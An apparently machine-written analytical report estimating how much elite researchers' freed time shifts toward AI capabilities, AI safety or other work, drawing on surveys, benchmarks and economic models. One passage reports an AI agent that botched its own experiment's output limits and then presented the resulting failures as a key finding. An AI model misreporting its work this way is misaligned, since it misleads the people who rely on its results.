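# Where elite research talent goes once routine technical work is automated

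## The question and the steps to an answer

Every research field builds on the results of a small group of top researchers. These researchers have always spent much of their working week on technical work such as calculating, writing code, checking proofs, analysing data and searching the literature. During 2026 AI systems began to take over a good part of this work, above all in mathematics and theoretical physics. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, as Williams reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A month earlier, in *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents (language models with access to tools) on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, most of which would take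 a world expert about a day or less. The best agent solved 49, at under $3 each. Meanwhile, prize-winning academics have been joining AI companies. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, cites a rough count by *The Atlantic* that found at least 80 current or former professors at four of these companies.

When AI takes over the routine technical work of a field, how much more research effort do the field's top people put into AI capabilities, AI safety and everything else than they would have anyway? How much does that extra effort speed up each kind of work?

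The words "would have added anyway" matter here because Silicon Valley has hired star professors for decades, as Tiku noted in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (2026), and began long before software could do a professor's calculations. In the best-known move of 2026, Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious honour in mathematics, in July and announced straight afterwards that he was joining OpenAI. According to Cohen's *The Math Superstar Who's Terrified of AI* (2026), he is going because the dangers of AI worry him. Automation is part of the background to that decision, but it would be wrong to attribute the whole move to AI freeing his time.

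### What AI takes over, and what it frees

An *elite researcher* is one of the few people at the top of a field, as judged by prizes, citations or peers, who produce a disproportionate share of its important results. *Routine technical work* means research tasks with a known method and a checkable result, such as standard calculations, coding, data analysis and literature search.

Routine technical work can still be difficult. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" research, in which known techniques extend an existing result. To solve one of them, a physicist has to find a paper about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime, rework its equations for four dimensions, write a program that solves the new equations and handles the points where they diverge, and read off a time. One of that paper's authors needed about a day. Before AI agents, the few other people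 who could do it would probably have needed several days.

Whole projects are harder. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) consists of 56 tasks that 42 physicists built from their own research. Each task requires the agent to review the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write it up. None of the 26 set-ups tested passed more than 46 of 168 attempts. The reviewers attributed the failures mainly to loose reasoning and weak expert intuition, and less to gaps in physics knowledge. So in late 2026 the limit of routine work lies somewhere between a well-posed calculation and a complete piece of research, but it is moving quickly. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reports that preliminary results shown in September for the 50-problem set were about 60%.

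*Freed time* is the hours that automation saves an expert, minus the hours the expert spends directing the AI and checking its output. If an agent saves a theorist 20 hours in a week and the theorist spends 8 of them writing instructions and looking for mistakes, the freed time is 12 hours.

AI can also unsettle researchers without freeing any of their time, by solving the problem they were working on. 量子位's *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a post in which Tsimerman wrote that a general proof of the Zilber–Pink conjecture in number theory would wipe out his main research area and send everyone in it looking for new problems, which he expected to be disorienting and exhausting. After proving the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge wrote of "a loss of a principal guiding light" in a statement quoted in Harrison Dupré's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann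 Hypothesis Using Claude* (2026). Researchers in that position have the same 50 hours as before but less reason to spend them on the same problems.

### Ways to move and places to go

*Reallocation* is a change in what a researcher works on, and it comes in three kinds that news coverage tends to run together.

- **A change of tasks within the same job.** Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, keeps AI agents running around the clock and has one of them search his old papers for errors, a paper a day, as Kagan-Kans describes. His field and his employer are what they were.
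- **A change of field.** Tsimerman had already shifted his focus away from number theory while he was still a professor in Toronto.
- **A change of employer.** John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, as Constantin reported in *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* (2026).

Far more people probably change tasks than change employers, but task changes leave almost no public record, so they are harder to count than employer changes, which are easy to count and make headlines.

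There are also three destinations. *Capabilities research* is work that makes AI systems able to do more. *Safety research* is work that makes AI systems behave as intended, or that detects and limits the harm when they do not. *Elsewhere* covers everything else, including staying in one's own subject, moving to another science and leaving research altogether. This category is too large to treat as a remainder. Cohen writes that when reporters asked the four new Fields medallists in July what they would do next, one planned to carry on with partial differential equations, one wanted to experiment with AI, one had absolutely no idea, and Tsimerman named OpenAI.

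Researchers should be sorted by the work they do rather than by their employer. Google and Anthropic have hired three prominent economics professors since May to study AI's effect on jobs, according to Tiku, and that work belongs under "elsewhere" even though AI companies pay for it. 爱范儿 reports that Google had for a time put Jumper on a team working on AI's coding ability, so he moved from proteins to capabilities without changing employer. Some work will be hard to sort. Tsimerman, for example, wants to use the formal methods of mathematics to evaluate how far AI has come, among other things, and a good measure of a model's abilities is useful both to people who want to contain it and to people who want to improve it.

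### Substitutes, complements and bottlenecks

A researcher freed from routine technical work could become more or less valuable, depending on how human and AI work combine. Economists have a few terms for the ways they can combine.

Two inputs are *complements* if more of one raises the value of the other, as having a printer raises the value of an ink cartridge. They are *substitutes* if more of one lowers the value of the other, as extra trains between two towns lower the value of a seat on the bus. AI can be a complement to a mathematician or a substitute for one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) repeats *Quanta* magazine's contrast between Alpöge's months of expert steering and OpenAI's October release of 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge's expertise made Claude's work more valuable, while most of the October results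 involved hardly any expertise after the question was posed.

The *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. For example, a restaurant can wash dishes by hand or by machine. If hand-washing becomes 10% more expensive relative to machines, and the restaurant uses 20% more machine time per hour of hand-washing to clean the same number of dishes, the elasticity is 2. If that ratio rises by only 3% because most of the dishes don't fit in the machine, the elasticity is 0.3.

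The value 1 is the dividing line, and the difference is larger than it sounds. Let H be human research labour and A be AI labour, both starting at 1 and equally important. In the standard formula, output is

(½H^ρ + ½A^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity.

If AI labour increases 100-fold and human labour stays fixed, output rises about thirtyfold with an elasticity of 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises only from 1 to 1.98, and no amount of AI can push it past 2, because the scarcer input limits output when the elasticity is below 1. One more good human researcher therefore raises output by a much larger percentage when the elasticity is 0.5 than when it is 2.

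A *bottleneck task* limits the whole result however well the other tasks are done. An airport with forty check-in desks and one security scanner can board passengers only as fast as the scanner screens them, so adding another desk only lengthens the queue. DeBardeleben (2026), in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce*, asks which tasks would be bottlenecks in science if AI did nearly all work at a computer better and more cheaply than people. His candidates are choosing the questions, getting access to the physical world, establishing what the evidence supports, and having an institution that can take responsibility for the decision. AI research has a physical bottleneck in *experiment compute*, the computing power available for testing ideas.

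### Why small numbers of people might matter

Where leading researchers choose to work matters, even though the top group in any field is a tiny part of the world's scientists, because they influence how other people spend their time. Tsimerman's post describes a whole community of mathematicians, postdocs and students working on special cases and strategies for a single conjecture. Whoever persuades such a community that a problem is worth attacking in effect decides how all of its time is spent. Agents extend this influence, because someone with Karch's habits applies one person's judgement to far more work than one person could do.

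One reason for doubt on the other side is that "elite" is defined by prizes, which honour what people achieved while problem-solving was scarce. 量子位 reports that Tsimerman thinks problem-solving makes up nearly all of mathematical research. If he is right, a Fields medallist's advantage lies largely in the activity that AI is now taking over, and it is unclear how much of that advantage survives a move to another subject. Chandra and colleagues, however, say that calculation comes late in physics, after somebody has built a theory, asked a good question of it and made the question calculable, and that current agents lack the "taste" for these earlier stages. They acknowledge that this view rests on their own experience and conversations, and that they cannot quantify it.

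### The chain

The estimate is a multiplication. For any one destination:

**effective researchers added = people in the group × share of their time or number that moves × productivity after the move × share going to that destination**

One effective researcher equals one established person working full-time at the destination. Productivity after the move is therefore the ratio of a newcomer's productivity to that person's, and it is 1 when the two are equal. *Switching cost*, the output, standing and time a researcher loses by moving to a new topic, lowers the ratio. Part of that loss shows up in the *pivot penalty*, the measured fall in a paper's or patent's impact as its authors move further from their earlier work. Exceptional ability may raise the ratio again, possibly above 1.

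The example is an imaginary group of 1,000 leading theorists who each work 50 hours a week, for a combined 50,000 hours a week. Every number in it is invented to illustrate the method and is not a forecast.

If a tenth of the group's effort moves, that could mean 100 people leaving completely or all 1,000 giving up five hours a week. Both come to 5,000 hours a week, but they are unlikely to be equally valuable. Five hours a week barely covers the reading in a fast-moving field, so the part-timers will probably be less productive per hour, although they keep their old careers as insurance. A theorist with 12 freed hours a week can give at most 12 without neglecting something, whereas one who resigns moves all 50. Cohen says Tsimerman has taken a leave of absence from Toronto, which counts as a full move while it lasts but may then reverse.

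If movers are half as productive as established people and a fifth of the moving effort goes to safety, safety gains 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 effective researchers. If another fifth goes to capabilities, capabilities also gains 10. The other three-fifths of the moving effort goes elsewhere, and 900 people's worth of effort never moves.

If each of the three fractions could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the errors could compound to put the estimate of 10 anywhere from about 1 to 80. That is a reason to support each factor with its own evidence before trusting any product of them.

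### From people to pace

Ten extra researchers enlarge a destination with 100 effective researchers by 10%, but one with 5,000 by only 0.2%. Splitting newcomers evenly between two fields of unequal size therefore raises the smaller field's growth rate more.

Growth in people then has to pass through whatever else limits the work. For small changes:

**percentage gain in pace ≈ percentage gain in effective researchers × responsiveness of progress to human labour**

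Responsiveness is the percentage by which progress speeds up when human labour rises by 1%. If we assume it is 0.3, the 10% gain in labour speeds up progress by 3%, and the 0.2% gain speeds it up by 0.06%. If everyone is already waiting for compute to run experiments, responsiveness is close to zero, and ten talented new researchers mostly make the queue longer unless they are much better than the people already there at choosing which experiments to run.

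AI agents complicate the calculation because they also do research. According to OpenAI's preliminary figures, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. DeBardeleben cites these figures but warns that throughput does not necessarily lead to scientific progress. The ratio is consistent with agents substituting for people, in which case a new arrival adds one worker to a pool that already has about three agents for every human. It is also consistent with agents needing people to direct them, in which case a new arrival may put about three more agents to good use.

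Timing also matters. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research itself. If progress accelerates in this way and agents substitute for human researchers, human labour would matter less each year, and ten researchers who moved in 2026 could count for more than a larger group that waited until 2029.

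## Measuring how much expert time automation frees

A researcher who stays in the same job can redirect only the hours that automation has freed. Nobody has measured those hours directly for elite researchers, so estimates have to start from indirect measures. In surveys, scientists estimate how much time AI saves them, but these are guesses about their own week. Benchmarks match AI's answers with the hours an expert would have needed, but they cover a chosen set of tasks and don't record how often those tasks come up in anyone's work. Output counts track how many papers come out, but not how many hours went into them or whether the authors understood them.

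### What 637 scientists reported

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom for *AI in Science* (September 2026). On average the scientists reported saving just under seven hours a week with AI, and they put most of that time back into research. Nearly half used AI every day.

Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of researchers who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The median share is therefore between a tenth and a quarter, probably near a quarter. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) says that researchers in health and the life sciences reported the highest share, because checking can require a wet-lab experiment. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes check a proof against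 formal rules.

About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection. So some of the time saved on coming up with ideas goes into adding to the queue of ideas to test. Codreanu told Gamble the team did not look at the quality of those hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

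The survey team came from Google, its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. All three lead authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, which sell the kind of tool the survey was about, though it is reassuring that the team published the unflattering numbers on checking. The sample is a bigger worry, because the team recruited through online panels, which, as Hall points out, may have brought in too many frequent AI users. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) reported on a survey with much better sampling. It invited every employee of two large German research organisations and got complete answers from 6,215 researchers, broadly representative of the two. But that survey dates from June 2024, before today's agents, and covered the use of AI tools in general. Neither survey singled out the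 top researchers in any field.

The seven-hour average covers only the researchers who reported net time savings, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026). It excludes scientists who saved nothing or lost time, so the average across all 637 must be lower. Because the savings are described as "net", respondents may have already subtracted their checking time, in which case subtracting it again would count it twice.

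Self-reports of time saved are also difficult because respondents have to compare their week with one that never happened. For example, the Texas physicist Andreas Karch has an agent that searches his old papers for errors. Going through a paper a day by hand would take him many hours, and he could fairly call them saved. But he would presumably never have done it by hand, so the agent frees none of his week and gives him a list of possible errors to look into.

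Usage logs remove some of the guesswork. In *Science at the Frontier* (2026), Liao, Shan and Chatterji, all affiliated with OpenAI, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked the AI to clarify, check or revise its output. For the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request needed more expertise. If elite researchers bring the hardest requests, they may spend a larger share of their saved time on checking than the average scientist does. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on similar logs from 207,000 research sessions. But logs don't record work done outside the AI tool, such as a physicist spending the afternoon redoing a derivation on paper.

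### Near-perfect on calculations, failing on real work

The two best-known tests from the autumn of 2026 seem to contradict each other. In the physics test by Chandra and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. If each of those would have taken an expert a full eight-hour day, which is a generous assumption, Astra did 392 hours of expert work for $116. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, and two models with freely downloadable weights solved 27 and 21. Cutting off web access made little difference, and Astra still solved 46. Each agent attempted the set only once in each condition, so a difference of a problem or two could be luck.

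In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published a test of six models on tasks that its own staff do. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none of the models, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the main findings.

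The difference has to come from the tasks and the marking, not the models. An earlier round of Epoch's test, in October, included GPT-6 Astra, which did so well at physics, and on average its work met only 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee.

The physics problems reach the agent fully posed, and a computer can check each answer against a key. Epoch's 11 tasks in October ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Much of that work is deciding what would count as a good result. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other AI models. It set their limit on output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Such a report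 could be worthless even if every calculation in it were correct. The low pass rates on *FrontierPhysics* showed the same gap between calculations and whole projects in physics.

The two teams also chose their tasks differently. Chandra and colleagues wanted a representative set, so they kept problems even if agents could solve them. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks once AI can do them will always make AI look somewhat worse than it is across the whole job, and the "no task" finding in November covers only the tasks still on the list.

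Neither score translates directly into freed time. Suppose a research article takes a person ten hours to write, and an agent's draft takes four hours to check and repair. The draft fails Epoch's standard but still saves six hours. A 98% success rate on calculations can save less time than it appears to, because a physicist working on a new problem has no answer key to show which answer in fifty is wrong. The graders in the physics test had a key, but even that contained mistakes. They had marked several more of Astra's answers wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions and saw that Astra's answers were right.

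How often the task comes up matters even more. A theorist who needs one day-long calculation a month saves at most eight hours a month, or about two hours a week, by automating it. If an agent can do each calculation for $3, the theorist might order one every working day. The agent would do around twenty days of expert work a month, but it would still free at most eight hours of the theorist's time, because nobody would have done the extra calculations by hand. The theorist would also have about twenty answers to read.

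The time saved may also be a student's rather than a professor's. Chandra and colleagues say that supervisors often give exercises like these to graduate students who are starting research. When an agent takes over such a problem, much of the saving goes to the student, and the professor saves mainly the time they would have spent supervising.

### When saved time is not free time

Researchers can also save time now by putting off checks. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) uses the term "verification debt" for the checking that piles up when people build on AI output before examining it properly. The output may well be right, but nobody has confirmed it yet. A scientist who saves 20 hours in a month partly by skipping six hours of checks will report 20 hours saved in a survey, even though those checks still need to be done.

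The backlog of unchecked work can grow very fast. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a short description of a topic or field, access to papers and software, and an instruction to make useful progress and not stop, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them months. The experiment replaced an enormous number of expert hours, but by the definition of freed time it is a loss for now, because it gave the researchers months of extra reading.

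*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) summarises a model by Grafström (2025) which suggests this could be the normal outcome. In the model, AI reduces the effort academics put into tasks it can automate, but it increases the effort they put into tasks that need human judgement and creates new tasks, such as verifying and sorting its output. Researchers probably end up working more, partly because of competition. Once everybody has an AI assistant, everybody is expected to produce more. Castellacci and colleagues note that this may not hold where the pressure to publish is lower. That exception could matter for elite researchers, since a tenured professor with a major prize is under less pressure to publish than most.

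### More papers, less understanding

Paper counts seem more reliable than people's estimates of how they spend their week. Castellacci and colleagues report that Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints and found that researchers who took up language models posted between 23.7% and 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. The largest gains were in the social sciences and humanities and among non-native English speakers, which suggests that the models helped more with writing than with hard technical work. Measured novelty did not rise by a comparable amount.

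A larger study, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern when it compared scientists who use AI in their research with those who do not. In the published version, which covers 41.3 million papers, AI users publish about three times as many papers and receive nearly five times as many citations. The range of topics that scientists study as a group, however, shrinks by 4.63%. The whole threefold gap can't be attributed to time freed by AI, because scientists who adopt AI may already have had more money, larger teams or more ambition.

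Incentives also push the counts up. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) describes a research system that rewards speed and volume, which makes AI attractive regardless of its effect on rigour. It cites a 2025 global survey of researchers in which 58% used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 22% of American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work.

STOC, the Symposium on Theory of Computing, is one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science. In November 2026 the public list for its 2027 edition showed 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous editions. By then the organisers had limited each author to five papers, made submissions public with the authors' names, and required a video for every paper in which an author explains the work. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee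 says it made these changes because AI has made it much easier to write a paper on an important problem without understanding it.

Theorists probably spent fewer hours on each paper, since they did not have twice as many hours in the year. Some of the hours they cut may have been when authors used to come to understand their own results. Treating the doubling as a measure of freed time would count that lost understanding as a gain. The videos are an attempt to measure understanding separately, and they take up some of the time that AI saved authors and reviewers.

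### The study that should not be used

For about six months, one study seemed to answer the question directly. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about materials scientists at a large American company that had introduced an AI tool. He reported that the tool took over more than half the work of thinking up new materials, and the scientists' time shifted towards judging its suggestions. He also reported that the output of the best scientists nearly doubled, while the bottom third gained little.

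In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT disavowed the paper, stating that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and called for its withdrawal. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), which had referred to the study, now carries an editor's note with MIT's statement. *A new golden age of discovery* (2024), a policy essay on AI in science, still links to the paper in its introduction without a warning, so a reader who follows the link may not learn that MIT disavowed it.

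Nobody can vouch for where the study's data came from, so its results can't be corrected as they might be for a small or biased sample. Its main claim, that people move from producing ideas to judging them, resembles what the 637 scientists reported two years later, but the study adds nothing to the evidence from that survey. Its claim about top scientists is more likely to mislead, because an estimate for elite researchers would need exactly that information. In the writing and coding experiments that Castellacci and colleagues cite, the gains went mostly to less-skilled workers.

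### Freed time for the 1,000 theorists

For the imaginary group of 1,000 leading theorists, assume that each saves seven hours a week and spends a quarter of that on checking:

7 − (¼ × 7) = 5.25 hours freed per person per week

5.25 ÷ 50 = 10.5% of the working week

1,000 × 10.5% = 105 full-time researchers

The seven hours come from a survey of ordinary scientists, and applying them to leading theorists is an assumption. Theorists have no laboratory work, so AI can help with more of their week, but many senior theorists already hand their calculations to students. The quarter subtracted for checking is also rough, and is probably a little more than the median scientist in the survey spends. Time spent writing instructions for the AI would also have to be subtracted, unless the scientists had already left it out of the seven hours.

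Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumption | Hours freed per person | Full-time equivalent for the group |
|---|---|---|
| Seven hours saved, a quarter spent checking | 5.25 | 105 |
| The seven hours already exclude checking | 7 | 140 |
| As in the first row, but a fifth of the group saves nothing | 4.2 on average | 84 |
| Twenty hours saved, eight spent directing and checking | 12 | 240 |

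The last row is a guess at what better agents might do. Its result is more than double the first row's, even though a larger share of the saved time goes to directing and checking the agents.

The figure of 105 full-time researchers is a sum of hours spread across all the theorists. Each gains a little over an hour a day, probably in pieces between meetings and teaching. The figure also overstates how much effort moves to new problems. The scientists in the survey put most of their saved time back into research, and much of that was presumably research they were already doing. If the theorists put four-fifths of their freed time into their existing problems, which is again an assumption, the hours left for anything new equal the work of 21 full-time researchers.

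## Finding which expert tasks stay scarce

A theorist with five free hours a week can spend them on the parts of a project that AI cannot do, start another project, or work on something new. The best choice depends on what limits the theorist's results and who else could do the work. Several recent models predict different best choices, mainly because they are based on different assumptions about how tasks combine.

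### When one bad step spoils the result

Economists call a production process "O-ring" when the qualities of its tasks multiply, so that one very bad task ruins the product even if the others are done well. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study what happens when machines take over some of the tasks in such a process. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so each automated task leaves more time for the remaining ones.

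Suppose a physics paper involves ten tasks, the physicist has ten hours, and the quality of each task is the square root of the hours spent on it. With an hour on each task, every quality is 1 and so is their product. If a machine then does five of the tasks at the old quality, the physicist has two hours for each of the other five:

output = 1⁵ × (√2)⁵ = 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7

If the qualities added up instead of multiplying, the total would rise only from 10 to about 12.1, or 21%.

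Suppose the machine does four of its tasks well but the fifth at a quality of 0.1. Output falls to 0.57, which is less than the physicist managed alone. The physicist should take that task back, which leaves an hour and forty minutes for each of six tasks and raises output to about 4.6. Leaving the fifth task to the machine makes sense only if the machine's quality is above 4.6 ÷ 5.7, or about 0.82. If the machine could do only one of the ten tasks, a quality of 0.62 would be enough. The threshold rises as the machine takes on more tasks because the physicist, with fewer left, would do each of them better.

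Gans and Goldfarb conclude that automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so judging tasks one at a time gives wrong answers. They also find that pay can rise under partial automation, because the remaining bottleneck tasks become more valuable.

The arithmetic depends on some assumptions that may not hold for research. One is that the physicist can hand over each task separately, when passing work back and forth takes time. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), Demirer, Horton and colleagues show that a firm may do best to give AI a whole run of consecutive steps, including some that people do better. They also find, in data on existing automation, that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones. Halfway through a calculation, a physicist might pick a better approximation than an agent would, but the improvement may not justify stopping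 the agent to read its work so far.

The arithmetic also assumes that skill at one task doesn't depend on doing the others. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, assumes instead that doing a task makes people better at related ones. If so, automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little, because workers still do some of those tasks themselves to stay good at the rest.

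People may also prefer some tasks to others. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, considers workers who give extra time to the tasks they enjoy. An employer who pays by the hour can set a minimum for each task but cannot stop workers from doing more of their favourites, which gives the employer another reason to automate those. Tenured professors have no such employer, so a tenured theorist who loves calculating may keep doing it long after it has stopped being the best use of their time.

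### Which questions are left for people

O-ring automation divides up the tasks within one project. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, divide up whole questions between different kinds of worker. They picture questions as points on a line from 0 to 1. The answer at the midpoint is known, and uncertainty about any other answer grows in proportion to its distance d from there. Routine workers extrapolate from the known answer. Geniuses work out the exact answer from scratch, at a cost that rises with the square of the distance:

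- value of a routine worker = 1 − d/q up to a distance of q, and 0 beyond it
- value of a genius = 1 − ηd²

Here q is the amount of uncertainty at which acting on a guess is no better than doing nothing, and η (eta) sets how fast a genius's costs rise.

Because geniuses are scarce and routine workers are plentiful, a manager who wants the most value ranks all questions by how much a genius would add and assigns geniuses from the top of the list until they run out. Routine workers answer the remaining questions within distance q, and the rest go unanswered.

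The table uses q = 0.25 and η = 2. Its last two columns add AI geniuses whose costs rise faster (η = 3).

| Distance from known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | Human genius's advantage over routine worker | AI genius | Human genius's advantage over AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.8125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

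Without AI, a genius adds the most value at a distance of 0.25 from the known answer, the point where routine workers stop being useful. Closer in, routine workers do a decent job, and further out, the genius's costs reduce the value. The peak stays at this point as long as η is at most 1/(2q²), which is 8 here, and moves closer to the known answer if η is higher. With enough geniuses for a fifth of all questions, the manager would assign them to questions at distances between about 0.22 and 0.32.

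Agrawal and colleagues then add AI geniuses in effectively unlimited supply. A question that no human genius takes now goes to an AI genius, so the human's advantage is the difference between those two:

(1 − ηd²) − (1 − η_AI d²) = (η_AI − η)d²

This advantage is smallest near the known answer and grows with distance, so the manager sends human geniuses as far out as possible. In the example, they move to distances between 0.4 and 0.5. Once the manager has reorganised all the work, routine workers have none left if η_AI is at most 1/q², which is 16 here.

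The prediction depends on AI falling further behind people as questions get stranger. If η_AI equals η, human geniuses have no advantage at any distance and no reason to prefer one distance over another. Even when they do move, the most a human genius can add to a question falls from 0.875 to 0.25.

Two other simplifications in the model matter for research. In the model, every answer from a genius is exact, so nobody has to check it, but in practice answers to the strangest questions are often the hardest to check. The model also leaves out the way new answers become known points from which others can work. This happens in mathematics, where a question far from everything known this year may be close to a published AI proof next year.

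Garicano (2025) asks what becomes scarce once AI is plentiful in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment written for the same volume as *Genius on Demand*. The answer depends on whether there is enough computing power for all the available problems and on whether AI can finish a problem without a person. If computing power is short, people have value because their work saves some of it. If computing power is plentiful and AI works alone, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs, and the income goes to whoever owns the problems. If it is plentiful but every problem still needs a person at some point, everyone has work, but differences in pay shrink because deep knowledge adds less when a capable AI is nearly free. In that last case, elite researchers would still be needed but would stand out less from everyone else.

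Radiology is Garicano's example of work that still needs a person. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and a year later AI beat radiologists on some benchmarks. By 2025 demand and pay for radiologists were at record highs, partly because of liability and because real cases vary more than benchmark images.

Garicano also points to the work of "packaging" a messy need as a task that AI can attempt, which includes specifying the job, providing data and verifying the result. People will keep creating new tasks as long as the answers are worth more than the work of packaging them. To package a problem for the 50-problem physics test, each contributor had to give up a possible publication or do a small research project, according to Kagan-Kans. GPT-6 Astra then worked through the whole set for $116. Most research questions can be asked without a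 known answer, so packaging one should take less work than packaging a test problem. Even so, a physicist's spare hours may be better spent making vague questions precise than answering them.

### More projects, each less finished

In the O-ring example, a researcher spends the freed hours improving one paper, but could also use them to write more papers. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, model that choice with mathematics that ecologists developed to study when foraging animals leave one patch of food for the next.

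A researcher in the model first spends a fixed time finding out how valuable an idea is, then drops it or develops it. Development includes required work, such as making figures, and optional work, such as generalising a theorem or ruling out counter-examples. Each extra week of optional work adds less value than the one before. The researcher should stop when another week would add more value to the next project.

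As a simple example, suppose every project is equally valuable and takes F weeks of discovery and required work. Spending b more weeks on optional work captures b/(1 + b) of the project's full value. The researcher gets the most value per week by choosing b = √F.

- If F is 16 weeks, the best amount of optional work is 4 weeks. Each project takes 20 weeks and captures 80% of its value.
- If AI cuts F to 4 weeks, the best amount is 2 weeks. Each project takes 6 weeks and captures 67%.

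The researcher used to finish 3 projects in 60 weeks and now finishes 10. The total value rises from 2.4 to 6.7, but each paper is less complete. Duede and colleagues find the same pattern in the general model. AI that shortens discovery or required work makes the researcher's time more valuable, so time spent polishing one paper means giving up more value from other projects.

AI has a different effect if it speeds up the optional work. If F stays at 16 weeks but optional work goes four times as fast, the researcher spends 2 weeks on it and captures 89% of the value, more than before. If everything becomes four times as fast, the researcher again captures 80% of each project's value and finishes four times as many projects. The effect on quality therefore depends on which stage AI speeds up most.

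Which stage of research speeds up also affects which ideas get published. Faster discovery makes researchers choosier because starting again takes less time. If the work required to publish an idea speeds up instead, they become less choosy, since a mediocre idea takes less effort to publish. The doubling of submissions to the theory conference STOC looks more like the second case.

Duede and colleagues deliberately assume that AI makes no mistakes and costs nothing, and that journals and universities do not change their rules. They also assume that the researcher wants the largest total across all papers. That last assumption fits a young scientist who needs publications better than an elite researcher whose reputation rests on two or three results. Someone who cares mainly about their best paper has more reason to put the hours into a single project, as in the O-ring example.

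In their model, however, elite researchers have a reason to stay in their fields. If AI lets a theorist get more out of every hour in theoretical physics, the theorist gives up more by spending an hour learning another field.

### The tenfold limit

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a simple way to estimate how far all this can speed up research. Liang borrows Amdahl's law, a formula from computing for jobs that only partly benefit from extra processors:

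overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share that stays slow + remaining share ÷ its speed-up)

Suppose 90% of scientific work is routine and 10% is insight that has to come in sequence, because each new idea depends on understanding the last result. If AI does the routine part 10 times as fast, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast. Speeding up the routine part 100 times makes the project 9.2 times as fast, and no further speedup of that part can make the project more than 10 times as fast.

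Liang also argues that the human effort in a project grows in proportion to its size. Any project with something new in it contains decisions that an agent cannot guess, so a person has to make them, check the output and correct the mistakes. Better agents reduce the human hours per decision, but a project twice as long still takes about twice as many human hours.

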